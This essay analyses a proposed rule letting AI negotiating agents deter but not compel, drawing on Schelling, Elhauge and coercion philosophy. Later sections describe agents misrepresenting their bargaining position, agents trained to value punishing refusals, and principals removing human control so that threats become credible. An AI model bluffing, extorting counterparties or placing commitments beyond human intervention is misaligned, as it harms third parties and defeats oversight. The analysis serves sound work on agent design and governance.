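# Permitting Deterrence While Forbidding Compellent Threats in AI Agents

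## Schelling's distinction and the rule built on it

Deterrence and compellence are two uses of a threat. A deterrent threat is meant to keep another party from starting something, while a compellent threat is meant to make that party do something, or stop or undo something it has already begun. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book about the bargaining power that states get from their ability to hurt one another. He coined "compellence" because English had no settled word for the more active kind of threat. He was writing about the Cold War, but the distinction is not specific to states, and many of his examples involve traffic, children and rowing boats.

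The distinction also fits software agents that deal with others on behalf of a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) mentions a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, already covers how Claude should treat the other side when it negotiates for someone. An agent that protects its principal will sometimes have reason to threaten, and a developer might want to let it deter but forbid it to compel.

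Suppose a small firm's AI agent is dealing with a supplier's agent that could copy the firm's customer list. The firm's agent might write, "If you copy the list we end the contract and report you." Or it might write, "Cut your price by 10% or we end the contract and report you." The first message deters and the second compels, but both threaten the same penalty. A rule that allows one and bars the other must therefore be based on the threat's purpose.

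### What a threat has to contain

A conditional threat is an announcement that one will harm another party depending on what that party does. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book, Schelling contrasts such threats with brute force. An army can storm a town without the inhabitants' cooperation, but if it threatens to shell the town unless they open the gates, it needs them to choose to comply. They will do so only if they expect shells when they refuse and no shells when they comply. Credibility is the degree to which they believe the threat. The assurance is the promise, spoken or not, that compliance will spare them. A bargain must also be possible, which means that the victim would rather give the threatener what he wants than suffer the threatened pain, and that the threatener wants it more than he wants the victim to suffer.

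Tobias Baumann, who writes on how threats between agents could cause great harm in the future, gives about the barest example possible in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and care only about money. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Suppose Bob puts the chance that she presses at p if he refuses and at q if he pays. On average, paying leaves him with 9,000(1 − q) dollars and refusing leaves him with 10,000(1 − p), so he gains by paying only if

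p > 0.1 + 0.9q.

If Bob is sure that Alice won't press the button once he has paid, an 11% chance that she will press it if he refuses is enough to make him pay. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she will press it even after he pays, the chance that she presses after a refusal has to be above 55%. If he thinks she is equally likely to press it either way, paying never helps him, however much harm the button does. Alice also has trouble making her threat credible, because once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing, at least if nobody else is watching.

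States run into the assurance problem in practice. Reid Pauly, in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a study of threats against nuclear weapons programmes, describes how Iraq's leaders concluded in the 1990s that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions on them. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors, and he chose defiance. Pauly attributes such cases to an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable. His evidence is limited to four case histories (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran). *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* offers a theoretical framework consistent with this, and ties the believability of an assurance to the threatener's power and reputation for restraint.

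### How the two kinds of threat differ

Deterrent and compellent threats both need credibility and an assurance. Schelling spends much of his comparison, in the book's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, explaining why deterrent threats usually meet both requirements more easily.

Schelling starts with who has to make the first move. To stop an advance, a defender can rig a trip-wire that blows up both sides if the enemy crosses it, and then wait. A driver who parks across a road deters in the same way, because whoever comes along has to decide whether to collide. Someone who wants the parked car gone has a harder job. He has to drive at it too fast to stop, so that only the other driver can prevent the crash. The firm's agent faces a similar difference. It can state its threat about the list on the first day of the contract and do nothing more. But if it demands a price cut and the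 supplier ignores the demand, nothing happens until the agent acts.

A deterrent threat also needs no deadline. The mines explode whenever the enemy crosses the line, and the defender hopes that never happens. A compellent threat without a deadline is only posturing, so an agent that demands a 10% price cut has to add something like "by Friday" for the demand to mean much. Choosing the deadline is difficult because the victim can't comply if it is too soon and doesn't need to if it is too far away.

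Deterrent demands also tend to be clearer than compellent ones. "Stop where you are" is simple, Schelling writes, whereas "Go back" raises the question of how far. A trip-wire's position often shows which ground is forbidden, and nobody could mistake what the Western garrison in Berlin was there to resist. In commerce, though, the compellent demand can be the clearer one. A demand for 10% is exact, while a demand not to copy the list leaves open whether the supplier may keep customers' addresses on file to deliver to them.

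In *Coercion Theory*, Biddle writes that a deterrer punishes if the adversary acts, while a compeller usually punishes until the adversary acts. Schelling's explanation is that starting an action is often the only way to commit to it. The compeller must therefore choose a harm he can bear to inflict for as long as the pressure takes to work. A trip-wire can threaten destruction far out of proportion to what it guards, because if it works it is never set off. A man who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is not believable until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Schelling's model of compellent punishment is a blockade, which does little damage on the first day and not much more on the second. The eventual damage depends as much on the obstinacy of the people inside as on the persistence of the fleet. An agent that withheld payments to the supplier until the price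 came down would be applying the same kind of pressure on a small scale.

Compellence is weakest in its assurance that compliance will end the demands. A deterrer proves his good faith every day that the other side stays back and he does not shoot. A compeller who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" has to persuade his victim that he will not then ask for a second mile, and he has little evidence to offer unless he has a long record of keeping his word. The supplier faces the same doubt. The demand for 10% does not rule out another 10% next quarter, and by giving in, the supplier will have shown that the threat works.

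Schelling adds two more differences. First, compliance with a compellent threat looks like submission. The Soviet government could not pretend that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway, whereas a state that never attacks need not admit that it was deterred. The second difference is what he calls connectedness. The response in a deterrent threat is usually linked to the act it forbids, as when troops stand in Berlin to defend Berlin, but in a compellent threat the link is often looser. Schelling concludes that these links are useful because they show the limits of what the threatener wants. For example, reporting a supplier for copying a list is clearly linked to the copying, but if the threat of a report is used to influence the supplier's prices, that link is missing, and the supplier might reasonably ask what else the threat could be used to demand.

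All this suggests that compellence should fail more often than deterrence. In a review cited by Biddle, the coercion scholar Alexander Downes looked at five empirical studies and put compellence's success rate at about 35%. This report has no comparable figure for deterrence, and there is good reason to distrust one. *Outline of Lecture 8*, a set of course notes on the subject, points out that when an attack does not come, it is hard to know whether deterrence was the reason. The claim that deterrence is easier therefore rests more on Schelling's reasoning than on counts of cases.

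### Where the kinds blur

Schelling warns against pressing the contrast between deterrence and compellence too far, and the cases he then discusses are important for any rule built on it.

The most common case is a threat to make someone stop what he is already doing. Schelling writes that such a threat "has some of the character of a compellent threat", since the other side must now change its behaviour, and the threatener may have to act first and set a date. The demand may still be clear, however. If the activity is discrete, like spy flights or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, the other side must stop all of it. *Compellence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Ohnishi, 2019) follows the same logic and counts demands to start something, stop something, or undo something already done as compellence. On that reading, "delete the copy you made or we report you" is compellent, even though the firm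 only wants to return to its earlier position.

Deterrence can also involve fighting. If an invader did not expect resistance, a defender may fight to show him that going on is not worth the losses, making the threat clear by partly carrying it out. A defender who has no hope of winning may still fight, or strike back afterwards, to discourage the next attempt. Schelling thinks the difference between deterring and compelling may disappear once fighting has begun, because the methods for holding disputed ground and for recovering it are much alike. The two sides' demands may still differ, since the side that held the territory before can point to the old boundary, while the aggressor often has no such obvious stopping place.

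Schelling's fullest example is Cuba in 1962. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against putting weapons on the island, but this deterrent threat failed. The Soviets could then leave the missiles where they were, while President Kennedy had to compel their removal. He chose a naval blockade. It could not remove the missiles, but once the ships were in place they could wait, and Soviet captains had to decide whether to sail into them. Schelling concludes that the compellent threat succeeded partly because it had "some of the static qualities of a deterrent threat".

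A less famous case from 1945 is closer to that of the firm and its supplier. French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left. The demand was compellent, but the French had moved first, and Truman applied pressure by withholding further supplies, which Schelling describes as "nonhostile".

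### The rule

The rule under study allows an agent to announce that it will retaliate if its principal is harmed, but forbids it to use threats to obtain concessions.

The rule restricts threats but not offers. In *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) treats both promises and threats as conditional moves that can serve deterrence or compellence. The firm's agent can therefore still seek a price cut by offering a longer contract in exchange.

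The two sentences also don't follow Schelling's line exactly. "Raise your price next year and we report you" is deterrent, because it requires no action now and only that the supplier leave things as they are. But it also extracts a concession if the supplier was free to raise its price. "Delete the copy or we report you" is compellent, yet few people would call the deletion a concession. Schelling sorted threats by timing and initiative, which help explain how a threat works but reveal little about whether anyone is entitled to make it. Alexander George, who studied coercion through historical cases, drew a distinction closer to the one the rule needs. Ohnishi reports that George divided compellence into "coercive diplomacy", for threats that respond to an unwanted act, and "blackmail", for threats against a party that has done nothing.

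By that test Alice is a plain blackmailer. Bob has done nothing to her, she has no claim on his $1,000, and the button is no use to her except as a threat. The firm's demand for a lower price is less clear-cut. Firms often haggle over prices, and either side may normally walk away when a contract allows it. Without the words "and report you", the demand would be ordinary hard bargaining. The threatened report serves the same purpose as Alice's button. In one version, Baumann also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press his button after Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Under the rule, an agent acting for Bob could announce that policy, but an agent acting for Alice could not make her demand.

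No developer or author appears to have proposed the rule in these terms, so one has to assemble it from several sources. Baumann distinguishes extortion from retaliation and gives a reason to treat them differently. Most agents lose from the existence of extortion, while the possibility of retaliation can sustain cooperation and so may benefit most of them. He does not turn this into a rule of conduct for an AI agent, and he concedes that the line is imperfect. For example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency could technically count as extortion, though most people have reason to want it.

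In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic separates principals, for whom Claude acts, from third parties whose interests still carry weight. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not break the safety codes that protect others. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and lets it treat another AI agent with suspicion if that agent turns adversarial. The guidance also lists "issuing threats" among the ways in which Claude should by default never manipulate users against their own interests, but the supplier is not a user. The passages on negotiation and on other agents do not distinguish between deterring and compelling.

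*Law-Following AI* proposes that the law should place duties on AI agents about as broad as those it places on humans, and should require developers to design agents that rigorously obey them. The law of blackmail and extortion would then limit the threats such an agent could make, even if those limits differed from Schelling's distinction.

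## Threats and warnings: would the act happen anyway?

Suppose the firm's agent writes to its supplier, "Cut your price by 10% or we buy elsewhere." If the firm has found a cheaper supplier and is about to switch, the message gives the current supplier useful information, because it can still match the offer and keep the business. If the firm has found no cheaper supplier and would keep buying at the old price, the message is only pressure. The demand is compellent in both cases. Telling them apart requires asking what the firm would have done if it couldn't have sent the message.

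### Schelling's warnings

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, made this kind of distinction before he wrote about compellence. In his view, someone who threatens to fight an attacker, or to cut his price if a competitor does, is only communicating his own incentives. By contrast, a driver who threatens to ram a car that does not yield, or a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents in wages, would not gain from the act itself. They gain only if the other side believes them and gives way, so they have a reason to commit themselves in advance to something they would rather not do.

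He suggested the word "warning" for a message that reports an incentive the speaker plainly has. A landowner who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A warning can help both sides avoid an outcome neither wants, although the speaker may still have trouble proving it is true.

The weak point in Schelling's distinction is when it assesses the speaker's incentives. He notes that a threat often takes two steps: the speaker first binds himself, then tells the other side. Once bound, he has an incentive to carry out the act, so the message that follows is "in effect" a warning. This doesn't hurt Schelling's analysis, which explains how threats work rather than who may make them. But it would be a large loophole in a rule of conduct, because an agent could turn a forbidden threat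 into a permitted warning by binding itself first.

### Elhauge's test

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Elhauge (2016) asks why courts enforce some agreements that one party won by threatening a lawful act, but refuse to enforce others. Courts call the bad threats "improper" or say that they show "bad faith", which doesn't explain much. Elhauge argues that a threat is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the threatened act would not have occurred if the speaker had been unable to make any threat. If the act would have occurred anyway, the message is a warning.

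Elhauge's best-known example is a 1902 case, *Alaska Packers' Association v Domenico*. A group of fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus two cents a salmon. Once there, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the fixed pay to $100. The company had put $150,000 into a cannery and could not find other fishermen in time for the short season, so it agreed, but the court later refused to enforce the raise. On the court's findings (which some scholars dispute), the fishermen had no good reason to quit. Quitting would have cost them the season's wages and the fare home, so without the chance to threaten they would have gone on fishing. Elhauge then supposes that another firm in Alaska had offered the men $90, and that the company had no real hope of collecting damages from them. In that case they would have left, so their demand for $100 would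 have been a warning. If a rule had forbidden the demand, they would have taken the $90 job and the company would have had no fishermen.

This test differs from Schelling's because it compares the situation with a world without threats. By Schelling's definition, a party that has already committed itself to an act is only warning, whereas Elhauge asks whether it would have committed itself if it could never have told anyone. The philosopher Robert Nozick judged threats partly by what the speaker morally ought to do. Elhauge relies only on a prediction of what the speaker would do, because silencing someone who is about to do wrong doesn't prevent the wrong. Bandits who would otherwise kill a farmer and take all his wheat leave him better off if they first offer to go away with half. Elhauge prefers a heavier penalty for the act itself.

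That is a sensible position for a court deciding whether to enforce a bargain, but it is less useful to someone designing the agents that might make the threats. Elhauge applies his test only to acts that are otherwise lawful, and an AI agent would likewise need separate rules about what it may do to other parties at all.

### Credibility, bluffing and purpose

A contrived threat can still be credible. Credibility depends on what the speaker will do after the other side refuses, while whether the threat is contrived depends on what he would have done if he could never have made it. The answers can differ because making a threat changes the speaker's situation, and Elhauge lists several ways this happens. A supplier that could not afford to withhold parts for good can withhold them one day at a time, expecting the buyer to give in before any damages fall due. Someone who threatens people regularly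 may carry out a threat at a loss to protect his reputation, and someone who has lost his temper in front of others may do so to save face. If the harm is terrible enough, even a small chance of it can make the threat work. A person with a gun to his head will sign almost anything to avoid a 1% chance of death.

Two other legal scholars, Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar, think credibility is the better test and that courts should enforce a modified contract if the threat behind it was credible. They start from the point after the threat has been made, when the target must choose between a bad deal and a real harm. Elhauge replies that enforcing the deal rewards whoever made the threat and encourages more threats. He also finds the test circular when reputation is what makes the threat credible. A reputation for carrying out threats is worth having only if courts enforce the resulting deals,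 so the threat is credible if they enforce them and not credible if they don't. The test therefore gives courts no reason to choose one policy over the other. As a rule for AI agents, a credibility test would also favour whichever agent was best at committing itself to its threats.

A bluff is a threat that the speaker would not carry out. Many contrived threats are not bluffs, but Elhauge would deter contrived threats whether or not they are bluffs. A successful bluff extracts the same concession as a real threat, and a target who mistakes a real threat for a bluff suffers the threatened harm.

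Elhauge treats exaggeration in much the same way, counting a threat as contrived if it overstates the odds that the act would happen anyway. In *Wolf v Marlton Corp* (1959), a divorcing couple who wanted to get out of a contract to buy a new house threatened to complete the purchase and then resell to someone chosen to drive down the value of the developer's neighbouring land. An ordinary resale would presumably have had some chance of bringing in such a buyer, but the couple threatened to make it certain. By Elhauge's standard, an agent whose principal has an even chance of changing suppliers may say so, but it makes a contrived threat if it says "we will switch".

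Unlike the distinction between deterrence and compellence, the test also doesn't depend on the speaker's purpose. A person may threaten you for your own good and still be coercing you. Purpose matters only as evidence of whether the act would happen anyway, because someone whose only reason for an act is its effect on you would probably not do it if he could not tell you about it.

The wording of a message is even weaker evidence. In *Is that a threat?*, Schiller imagines four friends choosing a film. One loses the vote and says, "I'm going home." He may be making a threat if the others could keep him there by changing the film, but if he has just remembered that he left the oven on, he is only announcing a plan. A parent who tells a child that a trip to the cinema may leave no time for ice cream can be making a threat in the form of a warning. "If you come any closer, I'm going to zap you"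 may only mean that the speaker's sweater is full of static electricity. A filter that searched an agent's messages for threatening phrases would get many such cases wrong.

### The proof, with numbers

Elhauge defends his test by comparing three outcomes: the parties keep to their contract, they change it as the threatener demands, or the threatened act takes place. Suppose a supplier has promised parts at a fixed price but now says it will not deliver unless the buyer pays 15 more. The table shows the results for two such suppliers, one whose costs have risen sharply and one whose costs have not. The buyer's losses are the same with either supplier.

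| Outcome | Supplier whose costs have risen | Supplier whose costs have not risen | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery at the agreed price | −30 | +10 | 0 |
| Breach | −20 | −20 | −25 |
| Delivery for 15 more | −15 | +25 | −15 |

The supplier whose costs have risen loses 30 by performing and 20 by breaching, so it will breach. If a rule prevents it from warning the buyer, it loses 20 and the buyer loses 25. If it gives the warning and the buyer agrees to pay more, each loses 15. A ban on the warning therefore hurts both. Delivery at the old price was no longer going to happen, though the buyer may still feel cheated because the contract promised it. Elhauge adds that the possibility of such warnings makes a contract more valuable from the start, because a buyer who knows that costs may rise risks losing 15 instead of 25 and can rely on the contract more.

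The other supplier makes its demand in the same words, and the buyer faces the same losses, but this supplier would earn 10 by performing and lose 20 by breaching. If it can't make the threat, it will deliver as agreed, which leaves the buyer at 0 instead of −15. The demand is a contrived threat, and banning it helps the buyer. If the buyer refuses and the supplier breaches, they lose a combined 45 instead of gaining a combined 10.

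In Elhauge's notation, C is the value of the contract, M the value of the modified contract and T the value of the threatened act. The buyer's ranking is C > M > T whether the supplier is giving a warning or making a contrived threat. The supplier's ranking is M > T > C for a warning and M > C > T for a contrived threat. The distinction depends on whether the supplier would rather carry out the act than keep to the contract.

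Elhauge also argues that a ban benefits even the threateners, judged from before they sign a contract. A buyer who expects contrived threats will offer worse terms, invest less in the relationship and perhaps make threats of its own. The ban also doesn't block any change that would make the parties better off in total, because the party who wants the change can pay for it. If a later delivery date would save the supplier 12 and cost the buyer 5, any payment between 5 and 12 will secure it without a threat. This part of the argument is less general than the rest because it depends on parties who deal with each other by contract and can price the risk beforehand. An agent that threatens a stranger has no earlier bargain to spoil, so the case for a ban then rests mostly on protecting the target.

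Rising costs alone do not turn a threat into a warning. If breaching cost the first supplier 40 instead of 20, it would deliver at a loss of 30 rather than breach, so its threat to breach would be contrived. A supplier that is making money can still give a genuine warning if another customer has offered enough to make breaching worthwhile.

The size of the demand matters too. The first supplier needs only a little more than 10 to prefer delivery to breach, so about 5 of the 15 it demands is unnecessary. Elhauge holds that a demand should not exceed the minimum needed to make the speaker willing to perform. He cites an illustration from the *Restatement of Contracts*, an American summary of contract law. The price of metal rises, and a maker of castings demands 75 cents apiece instead of the agreed 50. Its rivals sell the same castings for 55 cents, but with a delay of several months. The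 maker could be giving a warning if it refused to deliver for less than 55 cents, but its refusal to accept less than 75 is contrived.

This standard is strict, since it gives the buyer nearly all the benefit of avoiding a breach. Elhauge's fishermen, who could get $90 elsewhere and asked for $100, seem to fail it. It is also stricter than his proof requires, because a buyer who pays 15 to avoid losing 25 is still better off than if the supplier had said nothing. An agent held to this standard would have to state its principal's true minimum, which few human negotiators do.

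### Crossing the two distinctions

A message can deter or compel, and either kind can be a warning or a contrived threat, so there are four combinations. In the examples below, the firm would cut off a careless supplier's access to its systems anyway, and it has another seller ready. It has no interest in leaking files or reporting anyone except to apply pressure.

| | Warning | Contrived threat |
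|---|---|---|
| **Deterrent** | "If you share our customers' data, we will close your access to our systems." | "If you start competing with us, we will leak your files." |
| **Compellent** | "Pay the refund you owe us by Friday or we buy elsewhere." | "Cut your price by 10% or we report you to the regulator." |

An agent allowed to deter but never to compel could not mention the refund. The supplier would then learn of the firm's decision only when it lost the firm's orders, which is worse for both. The same agent could still send the message about leaking files, even though that threat would take away the supplier's right to compete.

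Leaking the files would probably be illegal, so an agent might have other reasons not to threaten it. But the firm could back a similar demand with a lawful act: "If you bid against us for the hospital contract, we stop buying your parts." If the firm needs the parts and would otherwise go on buying them, this is extortion too. It is a warning if the firm would stop buying anyway to avoid depending on a competitor.

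Forbidding all contrived threats, without distinguishing deterrence from compellence, would forbid too much. Suppose the supplier would gain 5 by copying the firm's customer list, at a cost of 20 to the firm. Once the list has been copied, a lawsuit would cost the firm 8 and recover only 3. A firm that could not announce its intentions would not sue, so "Copy the list and we sue" is a contrived threat. Yet an agent protecting its principal most needs to make threats of this sort.

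Elhauge's proof does not apply to this case. Silencing the firm would help the supplier, but only by letting it copy the list. The firm could also avoid a threat by offering the supplier something between 5 and 20 to leave the list alone, but then every other supplier would have a reason to ask for the same payment. In the contract cases, the threat takes away part of the target's existing right to delivery at the agreed price, whereas a supplier has no right to the list. Elhauge also sets aside cases in which the threatener already has the power to compel what he demands, since it then hardly matters whether the threat is coercive.

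The rule therefore has to combine his test with a question about entitlement. A warning is acceptable if the act it warns of is acceptable, whether the warning deters or compels. A contrived threat is extortion if the speaker uses it to get something without a prior claim to it, which includes getting someone to give up a lawful activity. The agent may still make contrived threats to protect an existing claim, and these include most threats of costly retaliation.

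### Incentives arranged in advance

An agent that is allowed to give warnings has a reason to turn its threats into warnings. Alice, for example, demanded $1,000 from Bob, and pressing her button would cost her $500. Before contacting him, she could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $600 if he refused and she didn't press the button. If Bob then refused, pressing would cost her $500 and not pressing would cost her $600, so she could truthfully tell him in advance that she would press the button if he didn't pay.

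Schelling describes many arrangements of this kind. A government department can spend its annual budget so early in the year that it urgently needs more money. A threatener can also hand the threat to an agent who is paid according to whether he carries it out and who bears none of the further costs. Once either arrangement is in place, what the party says is a warning by Schelling's definition.

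Elhauge replies by applying the test to the arrangement as well as the act. Alice would never have signed her contract if she had been unable to tell Bob about it, and without the contract she would have no reason to press the button. Her message is therefore a contrived threat, even if she now means it. He says the same of a company that takes on debt so that it would pay less in damages after a breach, or that lets its costs rise so that its contract becomes unprofitable. Courts have taken a similar view, reading the requirement of a "legitimate commercial reason" for changing a contract to mean a reason outside the control of the party that wants the change. Shavell (2007) supports this view on economic grounds in *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*, arguing that when one party engineers a situation to exploit the other's need, refusing to enforce the resulting agreement tends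 to work well, because nobody would have engineered the situation without the prospect of an enforceable contract.

When an AI agent makes a threat, someone else may have arranged its incentives. A developer might train a negotiating agent to value punishing anyone who refuses its demands. The agent would then punish refusals even if it could not announce this beforehand, so a test applied only to the agent would classify its threats as warnings. The test must also cover whether the developer and the principal would have given the agent this trait if no outsider could ever learn of it.

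A similar answer appears in the comments on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an essay on how rational agents should respond to threats. One reader objects that a policy of ignoring threats would lead people to stop paying their mortgages and lose their houses. The reply is that a lender who repossesses a house for its own benefit is not making a threat, unless someone shaped the lender to want this in order to influence the borrower. Another comment points out that companies already do something similar with people, by assigning complaints to staff who have no authority to negotiate and who keep their jobs by sending customers away with nothing.

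Designers can already adjust how an agent bargains in specific ways. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models react to a harmless threat exactly as they would to a harmful one. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's agent is meant to respond the same way if she instead threatens to burn the $100. Alice keeps her bargaining power, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. The researchers compared several methods on 101 scenarios. One used separate prompts to detect the substitute threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to that. Another fine-tuned the model on examples. Both methods reproduced the model's reactions to ordinary threats far better than simple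 instructions did.

These agents were receiving threats, and their designers wanted to reduce harm. The experiments show that a designer can make an agent treat an event as a loss purely for bargaining, even when its principal does not mind the event. They do not show that anyone has built an agent that likes to punish. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect that this technique will also be used to make threats. The ability to make binding commitments helps agents cooperate, but it also makes their threats credible, and such a commitment may be believable only if no human can step in. A principal who wants others to believe its threats therefore has a reason to hand over control.

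Elhauge's answer is right in principle but hard to apply from outside, because the target sees only the message, which may be false. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that misrepresent their bargaining position to secure an agreement, and reports that bad-faith bargaining has appeared in simulated trading. Contract law has long had the same problem with anger. A person may be angry enough to break a contract at his own expense, but anger is easy to fake, and people can work themselves into it because it makes their threats believable. Elhauge therefore thinks courts are right to demand an objective reason for the threatened act, even though some sincere warnings will fail that test. An agent's statement that it "would do this anyway" is no more trustworthy than a claim to be angry. The agent could instead point to a competing offer or a rise in costs that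 the other side can check.

Unlike a court judging a person, the agent's operator can also run the agent through the same negotiation many times with its ability to send threats removed, and count how often it still carries out the act. If the agent warns that it will breach but delivers in nearly every such run, its warning was false. This test would not catch an agent that someone had trained to enjoy breaching, so the operator would also need to know why the agent has its dispositions.

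The reasons will often be mixed. Suppose the firm sets its agent to cut off any supplier within an hour of a data leak. It wants to protect its customers and also likes the effect on suppliers who hear about the setting. It would probably have chosen a quick cut-off even if no supplier ever heard of it. A permanent ban on every company with the same owner would be harder to explain as customer protection.

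A language model could learn to take revenge from the human writing it was trained on, without anyone having planned it. Its threats to retaliate would then count as warnings under Elhauge's test, since the model would retaliate even if it could not threaten to first. They would no longer count as warnings if the developer noticed the trait and kept it because it won better prices.

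## Worse off than what? The choice of baseline

The definitions of deterrence and compellence both assume a status quo, which people can often describe in more than one way. Suppose a patrol boat finds a freighter anchored in a disputed channel. The patrol boat's captain can radio "Leave the channel or we fire" or "Do not stay in the channel or we fire". A rule based on wording would forbid the first threat as compellent and permit the second as deterrent, even though both require the freighter to leave.

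Another possible baseline is what would happen if the freighter's crew did nothing. An anchored ship would stay, so a demand to leave would be compellent. If the tide were already carrying the ship out, the same demand would only deter the crew from dropping anchor. This baseline is close to Schelling's question about who has to move first, but it works badly for software, which often keeps acting without any new decision. If the supplier's system automatically copies the firm's customer list every night, someone at the supplier has to switch it off to comply with "Do not copy our list tonight", so a plain demand to leave the list alone would count as compellent.

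Prices cause the opposite problem. While a contract fixes the price at 100, "Cut your price by 10% or we report you" is clearly compellent. Once the contract expires, every order is a new sale, and the agent can write, "Do not charge us more than 90 or we report you." The agent demands the same discount and threatens the same harm, but now tells the supplier not to do something. An agent that may deter but not compel could wait for the contract to expire and then make the threat.

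The rule needs a second comparison. A threatened harm would leave someone worse off than they would be in some other situation, the baseline. People on opposite sides of a dispute often choose different baselines. A reader commenting on Vladimir Nesov's essay *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* notes that when firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of putting people in danger.

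### What normally happens

Threats and offers have the same logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure. To tell a threat from an offer, one compares the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. The robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her life, so his proposal is a threat. A customer who turns down a holiday package gets no holiday, but he would not normally get a free one, so the travel agent is making an offer.

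The baseline is harder to choose when the firm already pays late. The supplier's contract gives the firm 30 days to pay, but for the past year the firm has taken 60. The firm's agent now writes, "Cut your price by 10% and we will pay within 30 days." If the supplier refuses, it will keep waiting 60 days for its money.

In his 1969 essay on coercion, Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If "normal" means what usually happens, the firm's message is an offer, since a supplier that refuses is no worse off than it was last month. But that is true only because of the firm's own bad habit. Nozick illustrated this problem with a slave owner who beats his slave every day, then promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat when judged by the moral expectation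 that nobody beats another person for no reason.

In another of Nozick's cases, an addict's regular supplier, who normally charges $20, says he will hand over the drugs only if the addict beats someone up. The addict is worse off than on a normal day, although morality presumably doesn't require anyone to sell him drugs. Nozick thought this proposal involved a threat too. Zimmerman (1981) explains in *Coercive Wage Offers* that when the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, Nozick took whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers the morally required course, in which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the usual one, in which he gets his drugs for $20.

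In effect, this tie-breaker always picks the baseline that is better for the recipient. The firm's message counts as a threat because the supplier would rather have the payment terms in its contract. If the firm had been paying after 7 days and its agent said it would start taking the full 30 unless the price came down, that would be a threat too, since the supplier prefers the earlier payment it is used to. An agent that had to avoid threats in this sense could never bargain by saying it would withdraw a favour once that favour had become routine.

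It could hardly raise a price either. When a baker who has always charged $2 for a loaf asks for $3, a customer who refuses goes without bread he used to get for $2. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that Nozick's baseline makes this a threat when it is only a worse offer. Zimmerman agrees, at least if the customer can get a better price elsewhere. In *Coercive Offers* (1988), Stevens compares the result of each of the recipient's choices with what the same choice would have led to without the proposal. He concedes that this makes any price rise by a monopolist a mixture of threat and offer, and that Frankfurt's answer seems correct.

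A baseline of expected events also needs a date. Stevens imagines a highwayman who points a gun at a traveller and says, "I am going to kill you." Later, with the gun still at her head, he says, "Your money or your life." By then she expects to die, so the proposal improves her prospects. Stevens classes it as an offer and argues that it is morally no better than an ordinary robbery. The firm's agent could do something similar by emailing the supplier on Monday to say it will report them on Friday, then offering on Tuesday to drop the report for 10% off. To prevent this, the baseline has to be what was expected before the agent's first message.

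### What the other party has a right to

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gives the best-known account that uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. On this view, the late-paying firm is making a threat, whatever it did last year, because it owes the money after 30 days. The firm that pays after 7 days and may start taking 30 is making an offer. So is the baker, because customers have no right to last year's price.

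These answers suit a rule for commercial agents, but the account has difficulty with cases where the speaker has every right to do the harmful thing. Stevens compares a blackmailer who will tell the press about an affair with one who will tell the police about an attempt to pervert the course of justice. An honest citizen should report the crime, so reporting it leaves the criminal no worse off than he ought to be, yet people call both demands threats.

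The firm's agent could easily face this situation. If the supplier really has broken a safety rule, the firm is allowed to report it and perhaps should. If the baseline is what the supplier has a right to, "Cut your price by 10% or we report you" then counts as an offer to overlook the violation, and a ban on compellent threats would not cover it. The developer would have to separately forbid the agent from offering to stay silent about violations in exchange for concessions.

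Zimmerman raises a different objection while asking whether low wages can be coercive. He points out that socialists and defenders of the free market both thought they were arguing about freedom. If they first had to settle what workers and employers have a right to, they would have to resolve their real disagreement before anyone could say whether the wages were coercive. He also describes a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. Zimmerman counts this as a coercive threat, even though the donor owes the college nothing and is asking for something just.

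Zimmerman's first point matters less to a developer than to a philosopher of freedom, because a developer needs to know what to permit and doesn't have to define "coercive". But if a rule is based on rights, every disagreement about rights becomes a disagreement about what the rule permits. An agent can look up a 30-day payment term in a contract, but not whether a large customer owes a small supplier notice before leaving.

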